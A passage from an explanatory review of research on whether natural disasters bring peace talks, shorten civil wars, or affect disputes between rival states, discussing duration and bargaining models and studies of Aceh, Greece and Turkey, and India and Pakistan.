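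If the link is real, its speed suggests that armed groups take advantage of disasters. Within a week, a group could notice that soldiers have left to rescue flood victims, but people would have very little time to lose patience with the relief effort and organise a revolt. The case studies in the same article also pointed to opportunity more than to new grievances, and the link was less robust over longer periods. The evidence suggests that disasters sometimes influence when a war begins in a state already close to one, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster to cause a war in a stable country.

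### Do disasters bring talks?

*From Tremors to Talks* (Kreutz 2012) is the most direct test of disaster diplomacy in civil wars. Kreutz studied separatist conflicts between 1990 and 2004, treating each government and rebel group as a pair. For each disaster, he compared the twelve months before with the twelve months after, looking for new negotiations, ceasefires and peace agreements. He reasoned that a government under pressure to deliver relief has an incentive to offer the rebels concessions.

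Talks and ceasefires became more likely after disasters, but the effect on signing peace agreements was smaller. The effects were strongest in democracies and after severe disasters. This fits his explanation, because elected leaders have more to fear from a failed relief effort, and severe disasters require more relief.

The increase in truces did not lead to a matching increase in settlements. A government that needs its soldiers and helicopters elsewhere has good reason to stop fighting for a few months, and the rebels may have their own reasons. But the two sides still disagree about who should rule the territory. In Aceh they reached a settlement less than seven months after their first meeting, but Kreutz's evidence suggests that disasters don't usually lead to one.

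Counting peace agreements may understate the effect, though. In his dissertation, *Dismantling the Conflict Trap*, Kreutz recorded how armed conflicts ended between 1946 and 2005 and found that many stopped without a victory or an agreement. If a ceasefire after a flood lasts and the rebels gradually go home, a researcher who counts only signed agreements will miss that the conflict ended.

The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because a war that was already winding down would look like a success for disaster diplomacy. Researchers could only tell the difference by looking at similar wars without a disaster.

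Severity may explain why some studies find that disasters affect talks and others don't. *The Severity of Natural Disasters*, a working paper by Chang and Oh, examined conflicts over territory and measured severity by the number of people who died in disasters over one, two or three months. Small disasters made negotiations slightly less likely to begin. Negotiations became significantly more likely only above a high death toll. Chang and Oh argue that after a minor disaster, each side still expects to gain more from fighting.

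This matches the Greek and Turkish earthquakes, where only the deadliest preceded a thaw. But very deadly disasters are rare, so the upper end of the curve probably depends on a few events. Hänze's finding also complicates the result, because heavy fighting can both make a storm deadlier and exhaust the two sides until they are willing to talk. The fighting might then cause both the death toll and the negotiations.

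### Do disasters shorten wars?

In a brief published by the University of Denver's Korbel School in September 2016, Aleksandra Egorova and Cullen Hendrix found that civil wars were less likely to end in years with more rapid-onset disasters, such as cyclones, floods and wildfires. They added yearly counts of these disasters, and rainfall relative to the local average, to data from a well-known study of how long civil wars last.

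They explain the result partly with an argument by the political scientist Joshua Eastin. An army with trucks and armoured vehicles depends on roads, railways and fuel, and a storm can destroy all three. Guerrillas on foot with light weapons need them much less. The government must also pay for relief while it collects less tax, so it has less money to defeat the rebels or buy them off.

More rain than usual also made a war less likely to end that year. Rebels often live off the countryside, and a good harvest feeds them. A drought can leave them short of food. In Somalia, the drought of 2010–11 reduced the Islamist group Al-Shabaab's resources and forced it to retreat from its positions in the capital, though the war went on. Egorova and Hendrix found that both effects were stronger in Africa and Asia, where more people depend on farming.

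They called their findings preliminary, and the brief gives the direction of the effect but not its size. They also stressed that the effect is an average, so some disasters may still help end wars.

Their result can be reconciled with Kreutz's. He studied only separatist wars and found the strongest effect after severe disasters, whereas they counted disasters without weighting them by severity. The two studies also measured different outcomes. A war can have more ceasefires and still last longer, especially if the fighters use each pause to recover, as GAM did in 2000. The end of the war is the more important measure for anyone hoping that a disaster will bring peace, and the average disaster does not seem to hasten it.

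### Which side the disaster weakens

The average effect of disasters on wars is not much use if a disaster helps the rebels in one war and the government in another. Ide (2023), in *Rise or Recede?*, looked for the conditions that distinguish such cases. He studied 21 armed conflicts in Africa, Asia and the Middle East during which a major climate-related disaster struck. After the disaster, six conflicts escalated (29%), seven de-escalated (33%) and eight did not change (38%).

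Ide used qualitative comparative analysis because twenty-one wars are too few for ordinary statistics and too many to compare by recounting each one. In this method, the researcher first chooses conditions that might matter and records whether each was present in each case, then makes a table that groups cases with the same combination of conditions. If every war with a certain combination escalated, that combination is enough to produce escalation, at least in the sample. Finally, the researcher compares combinations with the same outcome and drops any condition whose presence made no difference.

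Ide found that the intensity of the fighting changed only in countries highly vulnerable to disasters. There, the outcome depended on how the disaster affected the two sides' relative power, which Ide calls the power differential mechanism. The conflict escalated if the disaster gave one side an advantage and that side, usually the rebels, stepped up its military efforts. The fighting declined if the disaster weakened at least one side and the other couldn't exploit this. Ide's mechanism refines the idea that damage to one side invites attack while damage to both exhausts them, because a side that escapes the damage may still be too weak to attack.

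The evidence is only suggestive. Wars escalate and calm down all the time, and the 21 cases include no wars without a disaster, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 13 changes would have happened anyway. Part of the explanation also nearly restates the outcome, since fighting will usually increase, almost by definition, when one side "scales up its military efforts". The finding about weakness is more informative, because an observer could judge soon after a disaster which side it had hurt and whether the enemy was in a position to attack.

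The declines in violence, which Ide describes as temporary, also do not amount to a peace process. According to Lawfare's *How Climate Change and Natural Disasters Provide Opportunities for Conflict Resolution*, such a lull may give mediators a chance, because the groups that could spoil talks are less active. If so, less intense fighting can help negotiations, but mediators have to act before the fighters recover.

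### What decides who gains

Other researchers have tried to predict which side a disaster will hurt, using clues such as its location. Disasters that strike the conflict zone can reduce violence for a time, according to *Coping with Calamity*, a thesis from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. This is especially true of separatist wars in which the rebels are responsible for the local population. Rebels who have to feed the survivors have less time and money for fighting.

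Outside money can have the opposite effect. The Global Challenges Foundation review reports that areas of Sri Lanka that received more reconstruction funds after the tsunami had more violence in the following years, partly because the Tigers had a reason to seize those areas and take the money.

Disasters also affect rebels differently depending on how they make money from natural resources, according to research by Tominaga and Lee described in The World's *When it rains it wars* (2021). In normal times, rebels earn more by extorting payments from mines and farms than by smuggling, which requires routes and vehicles. After a disaster, smugglers do better because they can switch to other goods, while rebels who rely on extortion can't collect from a flooded mine.

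Zhao (2026), in *Natural Disaster and Conflict Dynamics in Civil War*, examined similar conditions with much finer data. Part of the study covers the war between the communist New People's Army and the Philippine government from 2012 to 2014. Zhao measured disasters by satellite-recorded rainfall, which fighting can't affect, and mapped which side held each village and urban neighbourhood beforehand. The pattern of control before a disaster, such as whether a village was surrounded by enemy or friendly territory, shaped what the armed groups did afterwards, and so how much territory changed hands and how much fighting there was.

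In Myanmar, Zhao found less violence after disasters where companies were running expensive extraction sites. The companies wanted to resume production quickly and had an interest in keeping the area calm. The effect faded as their licences neared expiry. This is good evidence for the explanation, because a company about to leave has less reason to keep the area calm.

The most unexpected result is that violence in sub-Saharan Africa rose before ordinary droughts but not before flash droughts. Zhao and NASA's Mahmoud Osman compared the two kinds, which do similar damage to crops. Ordinary droughts develop slowly enough for people to see them coming, while flash droughts arrive with little warning. An armed group that expects to be weaker in a few months can't trust its enemy to leave it alone then, so it may attack first. Disaster research generally treats warning as a benefit, as it is for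 evacuation, but in a war it may also give people a reason to fight early, unless somebody can guarantee that neither side will exploit the other's losses.

Each of these findings comes from one country or region. They support the idea that relative power matters, but the pattern of village control in the Philippines may not apply to a war with clear front lines.

### When a disaster follows the peace agreement

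Most research covers only the period before a peace agreement is signed. *Trading peace for hazard management?*, published by Maekawa and Gizelis in March 2026, examines how disasters affect agreements that governments and rebels are already carrying out. It covers 33 comprehensive peace agreements between 1992 and 2015. A database scores each provision of an agreement every year, from 0 for no implementation to 3 for full implementation, and the researchers used these scores to calculate the percentage of each agreement that had been implemented. They counted each country's natural hazards per year in EM-DAT and compared countries with and without UN peace operations.

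Maekawa and Gizelis expected peacekeepers to make a difference because fragile states come to rely on them for basic services. When a flood hits, the mission's engineers and patrols turn to relief, and work on the peace agreement slows. In 2021, for instance, South Sudan had its worst floods in 60 years, and the UN mission built more than 70 kilometres of dykes to protect the city of Bentiu. That December, the body monitoring the country's agreement was worried about delays in uniting the rival armed forces. They acknowledge that the floods were not the only cause.

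In countries with peacekeepers, the predicted score fell from about 70% in a year without hazards to 66% in a year with the most hazards in the sample. In countries without peacekeepers, it rose from about 69% to 71%, a change that could be due to chance. Further tests supported two explanations for the fall. One is that missions diverted resources to relief. The other is that the disaster changed the bargaining between the parties, because the UN delivers aid mainly through the government, which can strengthen the government at the rebels' expense.

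A loss of four percentage points is modest, and the comparison is difficult because the UN sends peacekeepers to some of the most troubled countries, where a flood might delay an agreement with or without them. Maekawa and Gizelis matched the two groups on past experience of hazards and on whether the agreement shared power, and allowed for income, population and the intensity of the war. With only 33 agreements, they could hardly rule out every other difference. When they left the previous year's score out of the model, their result for the presence of a mission held, but their result for its size did not.

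## Statistical studies of disasters and rival states since 2010

The study of disaster diplomacy began with hostile states, but researchers have done more statistical work on civil wars. The two studies that most directly address rival states reached opposite conclusions. Akcinaroglu and colleagues (2011) found that earthquakes can lead rivals to reconcile. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, found that disasters make the next military dispute come sooner.

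### Public sympathy in two rivalries

Akcinaroglu and colleagues compared Greece and Turkey, whose relations warmed after the earthquakes of 1999, with India and Pakistan, whose relations did not warm for long, to explain why the two cases turned out differently. They used content analysis, which applies fixed rules to count how often something, such as an expression of compassion for the other country, appears in news reports or other texts. They also used time-series analysis to track whether relations changed after an earthquake.

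A time series is more informative than a simple before-and-after comparison because it can account for an existing trend. Suppose two rivals exchange 20 threats in January and one fewer each month after that. They will average 17.5 threats a month in the first half of the year and 11.5 in the second. If an earthquake strikes on 1 July, a simple comparison will show a drop of six, even though the earthquake had no effect. A time series would show an effect only if threats fell faster after the earthquake than they were already falling. This is hard to test for Greece and Turkey because their relations began to improve only a few months before the 1999 earthquake.

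The researchers concluded that an earthquake can promote rapprochement through audience costs, because the public punishes leaders for hostility. Political scientists usually apply this term to leaders who look weak at home because they threatened another country and then backed down.

This mechanism has three steps: the public becomes sympathetic, leaders see that staying hostile would hurt them, and policy changes. Researchers can observe the first step in newspapers and the third in diplomatic records. The second is much harder to observe, because a leader who changes course in time avoids the harm. Evidence for it has to come from people involved in the decisions, such as the Greek officials who told Vathakou that they saw public sympathy as a chance to change policy.

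Two of the three researchers, DiCicco and Radziszewski, later described the mechanism more narrowly. In Duck of Minerva's *Coronavirus, Communal Violence, and the Politics of Rivalry in India and Pakistan*, they wrote that disasters reduce conflict between long-term enemies only when leaders already want rapprochement but fear public opposition. In the 2011 version, sympathy puts pressure on leaders who would otherwise stay hostile, so it could start a reconciliation that no government wanted. In the later version, it only makes it easier for leaders to pursue a reconciliation they already had in mind. The Greek decision to lift the EU veto seems to fit the later version much better.

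DiCicco and Radziszewski used the comparison with India and Pakistan as evidence that routine violence discourages public support for cooperation. This is plausible, since people who have recently buried victims of the other side's attacks may have little sympathy left. But they also doubted that Indian and Pakistani leaders really wanted better relations. If they were right, neither government would have acted on public sympathy, and the rapprochement would have failed even without communal violence. Greece could also offer its consent to Turkey's EU candidacy, while neither India nor Pakistan had anything similar to offer. Two pairs of states are not enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

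### How a duration model works

Lee and colleagues studied rivalries between 1900 and 2010 with duration models, which estimate how long it takes for something to happen. For a rivalry, this is the time from the end of one militarized dispute to the start of the next between the same two states. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) drew 2,369 such intervals, measured in days, from a standard dataset of disputes between 1816 and 2014.

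Some pairs have no further dispute before the data end, and statisticians call their intervals censored. Leaving these pairs out would make rivals look more warlike than they are, since they are often the ones that made peace. Treating the last year of data as a new dispute would be just as wrong. A duration model uses the fact that the pair stayed out of disputes at least until the data end.

The model estimates the hazard, meaning the chance that a dispute begins in a given period if none has begun so far. A common form is

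h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is the ordinary hazard t years after the last dispute. This usually falls with time, because a pair that fought last year is more likely to fight again than one that has been calm for decades. In the simplest version, x equals 1 in a year affected by a disaster and 0 in other years. The quantity exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means that disasters make no difference, a ratio above 1 means that the next dispute tends to come sooner, and a ratio below 1 means that it tends to come later.

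If a hypothetical pair of rivals had a 5% chance of a new dispute each year, a hazard ratio of 1.3 would mean that a disaster raised the chance to about 6.5%. In a thousand years affected by disasters, one would expect about 65 disputes instead of 50.

How much this matters depends on how long the effect lasts. If the risk stayed at 6.5% permanently, half of such pairs would have fought again within about ten years, instead of about thirteen and a half. If it rose for only one year and then returned to 5%, the chance of a dispute within ten years would go from about 40% to 41%. Even if enough data made it very certain that this one-year effect exists, a diplomat could reasonably ignore an effect that small.

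### Disasters and the next dispute

Lee and colleagues started from the observation that hostility between rivals is stable and changes only after a major shock. Other researchers had suggested that some shocks lead to peace, but Lee and colleagues expected disasters to lead to conflict. They thought that leaders who had failed to prepare or respond would turn to diversionary conflict to stay in office.

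Their results support this theory. Rapid-onset disasters shortened the time to the next dispute, especially in states with serious internal strife and in those with several rivals. Lee and colleagues argue convincingly that internal strife should matter because a leader already in trouble has more to gain from a distraction. Having several rivals presumably matters because the leader can choose the safest target.

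The model shows that disputes come sooner when diversion would be most tempting, but it does not measure motives, and some other explanations predict the same pattern. A disaster can worsen a civil conflict, which then spills over a border as refugees flee or soldiers chase rebels, even if the government does not want a foreign quarrel. Or the rival may attack because the country is divided and damaged. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which state made the first threat and whether its leader was losing support at the time.

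Earlier work on diversion gives another way to test it. *Rivalry and diversionary uses of force* found that inflation led to disputes between rivals, but that the effect depended on the type of government. Democratic leaders had the greatest incentive to divert attention but fewer opportunities, because their political systems are transparent. If disasters work like inflation, a disaster in a democracy should be less likely to lead to a dispute than one in a country where the press cannot question the official story. Audience costs should also be highest in democracies, so both mechanisms give some reason to expect better results there.

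The structure of the data also creates problems for Lee and colleagues' estimates. Large countries have more disasters than small ones, and some, such as India and China, also have several rivals. Unless a model fully accounts for size, an apparent effect of disasters could therefore reflect the foreign policy of large countries. A single Indian earthquake also counts once for India and Pakistan and again for India and China, so the two observations may contain little more information than one.

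Reinhardt and Lutmar, who edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, raise a different difficulty by treating disasters as processes rather than single events. A duration model requires a start date for the disaster, which is easier to identify for an earthquake than for a drought. But even an earthquake leads to months of relief, inquiries and rebuilding, and public anger may peak long after the tremor. Researchers who study only the next few months may miss disputes that reconstruction provokes.

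### Which side starts the fighting

Travis Nelson of the University of Vermont tested whether opponents attack a state while it is weakened by a disaster, and whether the stricken state attacks others. His article *When disaster strikes*, summarised in the blog post *Starting a War in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2010), covered disasters that killed at least 10,000 people.

Nelson found no case since 1950 in which an opponent started a conflict with a state recovering from such a disaster. States hit by disaster did sometimes start conflicts themselves, most often when the disaster had caused or worsened civil conflict and the government had managed the recovery very badly.

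That agrees well with Lee and colleagues' finding about internal strife, and it makes opportunistic attack a less likely explanation for their result. Internal conflict spilling over the border remains a possible explanation. Pakistan's war with India in 1971 shows how hard it can be to distinguish spillover from a deliberate attempt to distract the public. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in East Pakistan, and the weak relief effort enraged Bengalis there. Civil war broke out the following March, millions of refugees fled to India, and in December Pakistan bombed Indian airfields. The order of events fits Nelson's pattern, but the refugees and the rebellion explain the war better than any wish to distract Pakistanis from a cyclone a year earlier. India had also been arming the rebels, and its troops had already crossed the border, so a researcher could reasonably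 say that either country started the war.

The absence of opportunistic attacks also doesn't establish that rivals hold back after disasters, because disasters on this scale are rare. Suppose a sample had 40 disasters, each followed by a year in which the stricken state's rival had an ordinary 5% chance of starting a dispute. Even if disasters had no effect, about 13% of such samples would contain no attacks. Nelson's result is good evidence against a wave of opportunistic attacks, but it would take many more disasters to show that rivals hold back.

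### Fighting before the disaster

All these studies examine what happens after a disaster. Bas and McLean argue that the prospect of a disaster alone can cause a conflict between states, much as Zhao found that violence in Africa rose before predictable droughts. A state's rival can promise restraint now, but nothing would hold it to that promise once a disaster had made it much the stronger of the two. Scholars of bargaining call this a commitment problem.

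In another example with invented numbers, two states dispute a source of revenue worth 10 a year for the next ten years. A war would give the winner all the remaining revenue and cost each side 10. One state has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to it.

Suppose the threatened state knows that a disaster this year will reduce its chance of winning a war to 20%. A war next year, over the nine years of revenue left, would be worth only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 to it, and the rival would have no reason to offer more than that. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's revenue, waiting would be worth only 18, so the threatened state does better by fighting now.

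If the chance of the disaster were only 10%, waiting would be worth up to 10 + 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 8, or about 42, since a war next year would be worth 35 without a disaster. The rival could then offer enough to prevent a war. The problem arises only if the disaster is large enough, likely enough, and falls mainly on one side. An earthquake that weakened both states equally would leave their chances of winning the same.

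Bas and McLean separated the effect of disaster risk from the effect of actual disasters, and found that higher risk was associated with a higher likelihood of conflict between states. The argument that risk encourages conflict fits earthquakes less well than droughts. A government may know that its country lies on a dangerous fault, but because the next large earthquake could come tomorrow or in 80 years, it has little reason to start a war now.

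If, as this study found, disaster-prone rivals fight more often even in years without a disaster, a researcher who compares them with rivals in safer places will blame disasters for disputes that the risk of disaster caused. Comparing the same pair before and after a disaster avoids this problem, but if the two states were already fighting because they expected one, the disaster may seem to have changed nothing.

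### Do the two main results conflict?

The studies measured different things, as a comparison makes plain.

| Study | States | Disasters | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akcinaroglu and colleagues | Greece and Turkey, India and Pakistan | Earthquakes | Rapprochement | Possible, but routine violence discourages it |
| Nelson | Stricken states and their opponents since 1950 | Those that killed 10,000 or more | Who starts a conflict | Sometimes the stricken state, never its opponent |
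| Bas and McLean | States facing different levels of risk | Expected ones | Conflict between states | More likely at higher risk |
| Lee and colleagues | Rivals, 1900–2010 | Rapid-onset | Time to the next dispute | Shorter |

Rival states can improve relations and still have a new dispute within a few years. Greece and Turkey kept intercepting each other's aircraft throughout the thaw that began in 1999, and a pilot died in 2006. A researcher recording political relations would call those years a success, but one measuring the time between disputes might find little improvement.

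Both results could also be right, because one is an average and the other describes what is possible. If 1,000 pairs of rivals each had a 5% yearly risk of a dispute, about 50 disputes would normally begin in a year. A disaster that struck every pair might raise the risk to 8% in 800 of them and lower it to 1% in the other 200, where the leaders wanted to reconcile. There would then be about 66 disputes, and a researcher would report a hazard ratio of about 1.3 and conclude that disasters make rivals more hostile. That would be true on average, even though a fifth of the pairs had become much safer. Akcinaroglu and colleagues may have studied one pair from each group.

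The severity of a disaster may matter too. "Rapid-onset" covers storms and floods as well as earthquakes, most of them much smaller than the earthquake of August 1999. A flood that kills 50 people can embarrass a minister without attracting any sympathy abroad. If only very deadly disasters produce enough compassion to influence leaders, they will have little effect on an average of mostly smaller ones.

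Some disagreement remains, because one mechanism depends on sympathy in the rival country and the other on anger in the stricken one. The same earthquake could produce both, putting the rival's leader under pressure to be kind while the stricken country's leader sought a confrontation. Neither theory predicts which would prevail, and nobody has yet measured both publics' reactions across a large sample of disasters.

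For now, the evidence that disputes increase after disasters is broader, because it covers 111 years and many rivalries, while the evidence for reconciliation comes from one success and one failure. The evidence on mechanisms is more evenly balanced, because Akcinaroglu and colleagues looked for public compassion directly, whereas Lee and colleagues inferred diversion from when and where disputes occurred. For an unknown pair of rivals, the most reasonable prediction is no reconciliation and a somewhat higher risk of a dispute. If both governments were known to have been holding quiet talks, there would be good reason to predict otherwise.

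The risk of war can stay low even when the risk of disputes rises, because many militarized disputes consist only of threats or displays of force. If one dispute in 25 became a war, raising the yearly risk of a dispute from 5% to 6.5% would raise the risk of war from 0.2% to 0.26%. This is compatible with the Global Challenges Foundation review, which relies on Streich and Mislan (2014) for the view that disasters are unlikely to cause wars between states. Canavan and Ide likewise found that the evidence for a higher risk was strongest for low-intensity conflicts, although their review covers political conflicts of all kinds. Of the studies they reviewed, 23% argued that disasters reduce the risk of conflict.

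### Aid as a tool of rivalry

Several recent studies examine aid instead of conflict and suggest that help from a rival is weak evidence of warmer relations. In *Keeping Friends Close, But Enemies Closer*, Cheng and Minhas (2021) argue that donors use disasters to gain influence over strategic opponents through humanitarian and civil society aid, but keep long-term development aid for their allies, whether or not a disaster has struck. This fits the American habit of sending hurricane aid to Cuba through private groups, and suggests that Castro's suspicions had some basis besides pride.

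Strategic interests also affect the speed of aid. Fuchs and Siewers (2025), in *The Speed of Aid*, followed the daily aid decisions of 43 donor countries after 516 fast-onset disasters between 2000 and 2022, and found that donors decided faster when they had stronger strategic interests at stake. A rival's quick offer may be sincere, as journalists often assume, but a government will also hurry if it wants influence or doesn't want a competitor to arrive first.

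*How Border Disputes Influence Disaster Response* (Lappe, Mitchell and Pizzi, August 2026) shows that territorial disputes also affect relief inside a country. The study uses 3,609 observations of disaster response in the regions of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru from 1900 to 2020. Security forces and international actors were more likely to respond in areas with an active territorial dispute. Once the states had settled the claim, the military, civil defence agencies, national leaders, international organisations and other states became less likely to help. A government apparently has a reason to show its presence on land that a neighbour claims, and loses that reason once the claim is settled.

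Peace may therefore reduce the help disaster victims receive, the opposite of what disaster diplomacy leads people to hope for. The result also complicates the diversion theory, because if governments respond most readily in disputed areas, neglected and angry survivors will more often live elsewhere. But relief also brings soldiers to the border where a neighbour is most likely to misread their arrival. The study does not measure whether disputes followed.

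Ide and colleagues are more hopeful about relief between states. They studied Australian aid after the 2018 earthquake in Sulawesi, Indonesia, and the 2022 volcanic eruption in Tonga. They conclude that disasters create opportunities for diplomacy, which can reduce the risk of conflict, perhaps temporarily, though governments may also politicise the relief. But neither Indonesia nor Tonga was an enemy of Australia, so these cases show what aid can do for an already workable relationship and provide little evidence about rivals that threaten each other with force.

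### How few great powers the data contain

Studies of rivalries have fewer cases than the number of disputes suggests. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* used a duration model to study when rivalries end, with a sample of 63 enduring rivalries. Most lasting rivals are neighbours with a disputed border or island, so estimates from such samples mainly describe countries like Greece and Turkey or India and Pakistan.

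There are very few pairs of great powers. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council form only ten, and three of these have clearly been lasting rivalries since 1945: the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States and China, and China and the Soviet Union. Data that begin in 1900 add older pairs, such as Britain and Germany, but these states had no nuclear weapons at the time and went to war with each other twice. Each of the many US-Soviet disputes is an observation in a duration model, but they all come from one relationship with the same weapons and ideological quarrel.

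Very deadly disasters in these pairs are rarer still. The Tangshan earthquake of July 1976 killed more than 240,000 people in China, which refused foreign aid. China and the United States established full diplomatic relations in 1979, but they had been moving towards this since President Nixon's visit in 1972. In December 1988 an earthquake killed about 25,000 people in Soviet Armenia, and the Soviet government accepted American help. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles a year earlier. Relations were already improving in both cases, and two earthquakes are too few to estimate a hazard ratio for great powers.

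## Why the effect usually fades, and whether the standard is fair

Ilan Kelman still holds the view he reached in his 2012 book, that disasters can speed up existing diplomacy for a few months but matter less than other factors over years. On his website, Disaster Diplomacy, he adds that disasters sometimes make conflicts worse. He sums up these findings by saying that politicians rarely give disasters a high priority.

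Later research gives little reason to drop these points. Kreutz's study of separatist wars found more talks and ceasefires after disasters but a smaller effect on peace agreements. Lee and colleagues found that disputes between rivals came sooner after disasters. PreventionWeb's *Critiquing and joining intersections of disaster, conflict, and peace research*, which summarises a later review, also reports a lack of evidence that disaster-related activities create new directions for conflict or peace.

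Kelman argues that a pre-existing basis is necessary but not enough, and in 2014 he gave climate change as an example. Governments had a permanent UN negotiating forum and long warning of the danger, and low-lying island countries such as Tuvalu and the Maldives faced shortages of fresh water and food. Yet after twenty years of meetings, governments still had no lasting, binding agreement on the causes and consequences. The example is dated, since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and it is also limited because most of the countries involved were not enemies. Still, it shows that negotiations over a shared threat can stall for a very long time even when all the parties are already meeting.

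### How the effect wears off

Public attention probably fades first. A rival's earthquake fills the news for a few weeks, and then people return to prices, elections and their own problems. If leaders became friendlier because voters felt compassion, they can turn hostile again once voters stop thinking about the victims.

Relief work ends soon afterwards. Officials who called each other every day about flights and border crossings have nothing left to arrange, and they stop calling unless someone gives them another joint task. Reconstruction takes years, but most of it happens inside one country, and the money can cause new quarrels, as it did in Sri Lanka.

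A change of leader can also end a thaw. A successor may not share the previous leader's reasons for seeking better relations, and may have won office by attacking them. Kelman's example is Rajapaksa's election in Sri Lanka. But the thaw between Greece and Turkey after 1999 survived a change of leader.

Meanwhile, the original dispute remains unresolved. A flood does not settle who owns an island or who should govern a province, and relief workers have no authority to discuss these questions. People may also believe that an old injustice matters more than present suffering. Some leaders benefit from the conflict, and Kelman thinks the parties in Sri Lanka did not seek peace partly because continuing the war brought personal power.

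Finally, neither side can bind itself to keep the concessions it made during the emergency. A government that needs its soldiers for flood relief might promise rebels more autonomy, but it can withdraw the promise when the soldiers are free again. The rebels know this, so the promise is worth less to them.

Some of these steps have better support than others. Kelman's list of long-term factors includes changes of leader, distrust and historical grievances, but not fading attention or the end of relief. Those two are plausible and fit the weeks and months he calls the short term, but they rest more on common sense than on measurement.

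### A temporary shock in a formal model

Theorists have worked out the problem of broken promises more exactly than the others. Sawada (2025), in *Natural Disasters, Asymmetric Exposure, and War*, models a game between two rivals, either states or groups within a state, that own equal resources. In each period, a disaster strikes with a fixed probability and destroys half of their combined resources. The rest is divided at random, with one side keeping a share z and the other 1 − z.

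Both sides see the damage and then decide whether to attack. If neither does, they recover fully and the game continues. If either attacks, the war uses up some of that period's resources, and the winner owns everything from then on. The first side's chance of winning is 1/2 in a normal period. After a disaster, it is z, the first side's share of the surviving resources, so a side that has 80% of them has an 80% chance of winning.

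These rivals would never fight if there were no disasters, or if every disaster hurt them equally, because war is costly and neither would have an advantage. Only unequal damage, or the expectation of it, makes them fight. The main result for two sides that are about equally exposed to disasters is:

Pr(war | disaster) > Pr(war | no disaster) = 0

In Sawada's model, the two rivals stay at peace in normal periods and fight only after a disaster that hurts one much more than the other. The side that suffered less attacks at once, because its advantage will be gone by the next period. In one numerical example, a side attacks if its chance of winning is at least 70%.

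The inequality reverses if one side is much more exposed than the other. The exposed side then attacks in the first period without a disaster, while it still has an even chance of winning. Bas and McLean made the same argument about expected disasters, but in Sawada's version disasters can recur and societies recover from them. A researcher who compared periods with and without disasters would find less war after disasters and might conclude that they bring peace, even though fear of a disaster caused the war.

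The reversal can be very small. In Sawada's example of unequal exposure, war is certain when no disaster strikes. After a disaster, the two sides stay at peace only if the exposed side's chance of winning is between about 45.5% and 47.5%. Given the example's distribution of damage, this would happen after roughly one disaster in a thousand.

The main version of the model does not let the weaker side buy peace. An appendix does, and war is still possible there if it is cheap enough and the damage can be very one-sided. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals share an income of 20 a year equally and have ten years left. This year a disaster cuts the income to 10 and gives one of them an 80% chance of winning a war, which would cost it 10. The winner would take this year's 10 and the 180 from the following nine years, so attacking is worth 0.8 × 190 − 10 = 142 to the stronger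 side.

The weaker side can offer all of this year's income, which is 10. Equal shares in later years would bring the stronger side another 90, for a total of 100. To prevent the attack, the weaker side would have to promise at least 42 more from its future income. But next year the two sides will be evenly matched again, and an attack would be worth only 0.5 × 180 − 10 = 80 to the side that is now stronger. That is less than the 90 it would get from equal shares, so it could not credibly threaten war to collect what it was promised. The weaker side would have no reason to pay, and both sides know this in advance.

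Bargaining fails when the stronger side's advantage is both large and temporary. If the disaster had raised that side's chance of winning to only 55%, attacking would be worth 94.5, and the weaker side could prevent an attack with a payment this year.

The same problem with promises helps to explain why concessions made after a disaster often don't last. A side that concedes something because it is weak this year will want it back when it recovers. But the model can't show how a disaster might improve relations, because its rivals either leave each other alone or fight a final war.

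The evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Sawada compared 43,194 battles in Africa between 1997 and 2018 with how wet each area had been the month before. If exposed groups attack before droughts, battles in wet periods should more often be between unequally exposed sides. As a rough measure, Sawada treated a government and a rebel group as unequally exposed, and two groups outside the government as about equally exposed. The estimates imply that government forces took part in about 65% of battles after extreme drought and 71% after extremely wet conditions. But droughts could also lead to more clashes between herders and farmers, which would lower the government's share even if nobody attacked in advance. Some countries, including Cameroon and Zimbabwe, did not fit the prediction.

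The model also covers only disasters that people can foresee to some extent, such as storms and droughts, so it leaves out the earthquakes behind most of the famous cases. Travis Nelson's study of very deadly disasters suggests that the opportunistic attacks the model predicts are rare between states.

### Is the standard too high?

Kelman wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet identified a successful case of new diplomacy based only on disaster-related activities. Critics can accept this and still object that it is the wrong test, because a disaster that only catalyses existing diplomacy may still decide its outcome. If a disaster makes talks succeed that would otherwise have failed, the people who would have died in the war have little reason to care that the talks began before the disaster.

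A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the standard could miss. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of enemies are holding talks. Without a disaster, 30% of the talks would succeed, and with one, 60% would. If a disaster struck every pair, there would be 600 successes instead of 300. Assuming that disasters never wreck talks, 300 of the 600 would have succeeded anyway and the other 300 needed the disaster:

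(0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50

Half of the settlements would therefore not have happened without the disaster, but none would count as new diplomacy because all 600 pairs were already talking.

The assumption that disasters never wreck talks is probably false, since Kelman's third point is that they sometimes make conflicts worse. If disasters wrecked 100 of the 300 talks that would have succeeded without one, only 200 of the 600 successes would have happened anyway, and two-thirds would have needed the disaster. So at these success rates, at least half of the successes needed a disaster. But if disasters wrecked those 100 talks, they also prevented 100 pairs from making peace, which an account of the successes alone would leave out.

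The reply to the critics is that nobody knows the real rates. If talks succeeded 55% of the time without a disaster instead of 30%, the minimum share would fall from half to about 8%. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of comparable talks that no disaster interrupted, including secret ones that failed and never became public. A disaster's effect also depends on its severity and on how close the parties already were, so a single average would be a poor guide to Aceh. Kelman says we will never know the answer for Aceh, which is fair, but that uncertainty applies equally to the claim that the disaster was unimportant.

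The best standard depends on the question. Kelman's standard, whether disasters have ever opened relations with a government that refuses all contact, is right for a diplomat who wants to know whether an earthquake will do so. It is a poor guide for a mediator whose talks are stuck when a flood hits both sides, and who needs to know whether the chance of success has gone up, and by how much. When Kelman and Gaillard called every case examined in detail a failure, they answered the diplomat's question, but their wording seems to answer the mediator's as well.

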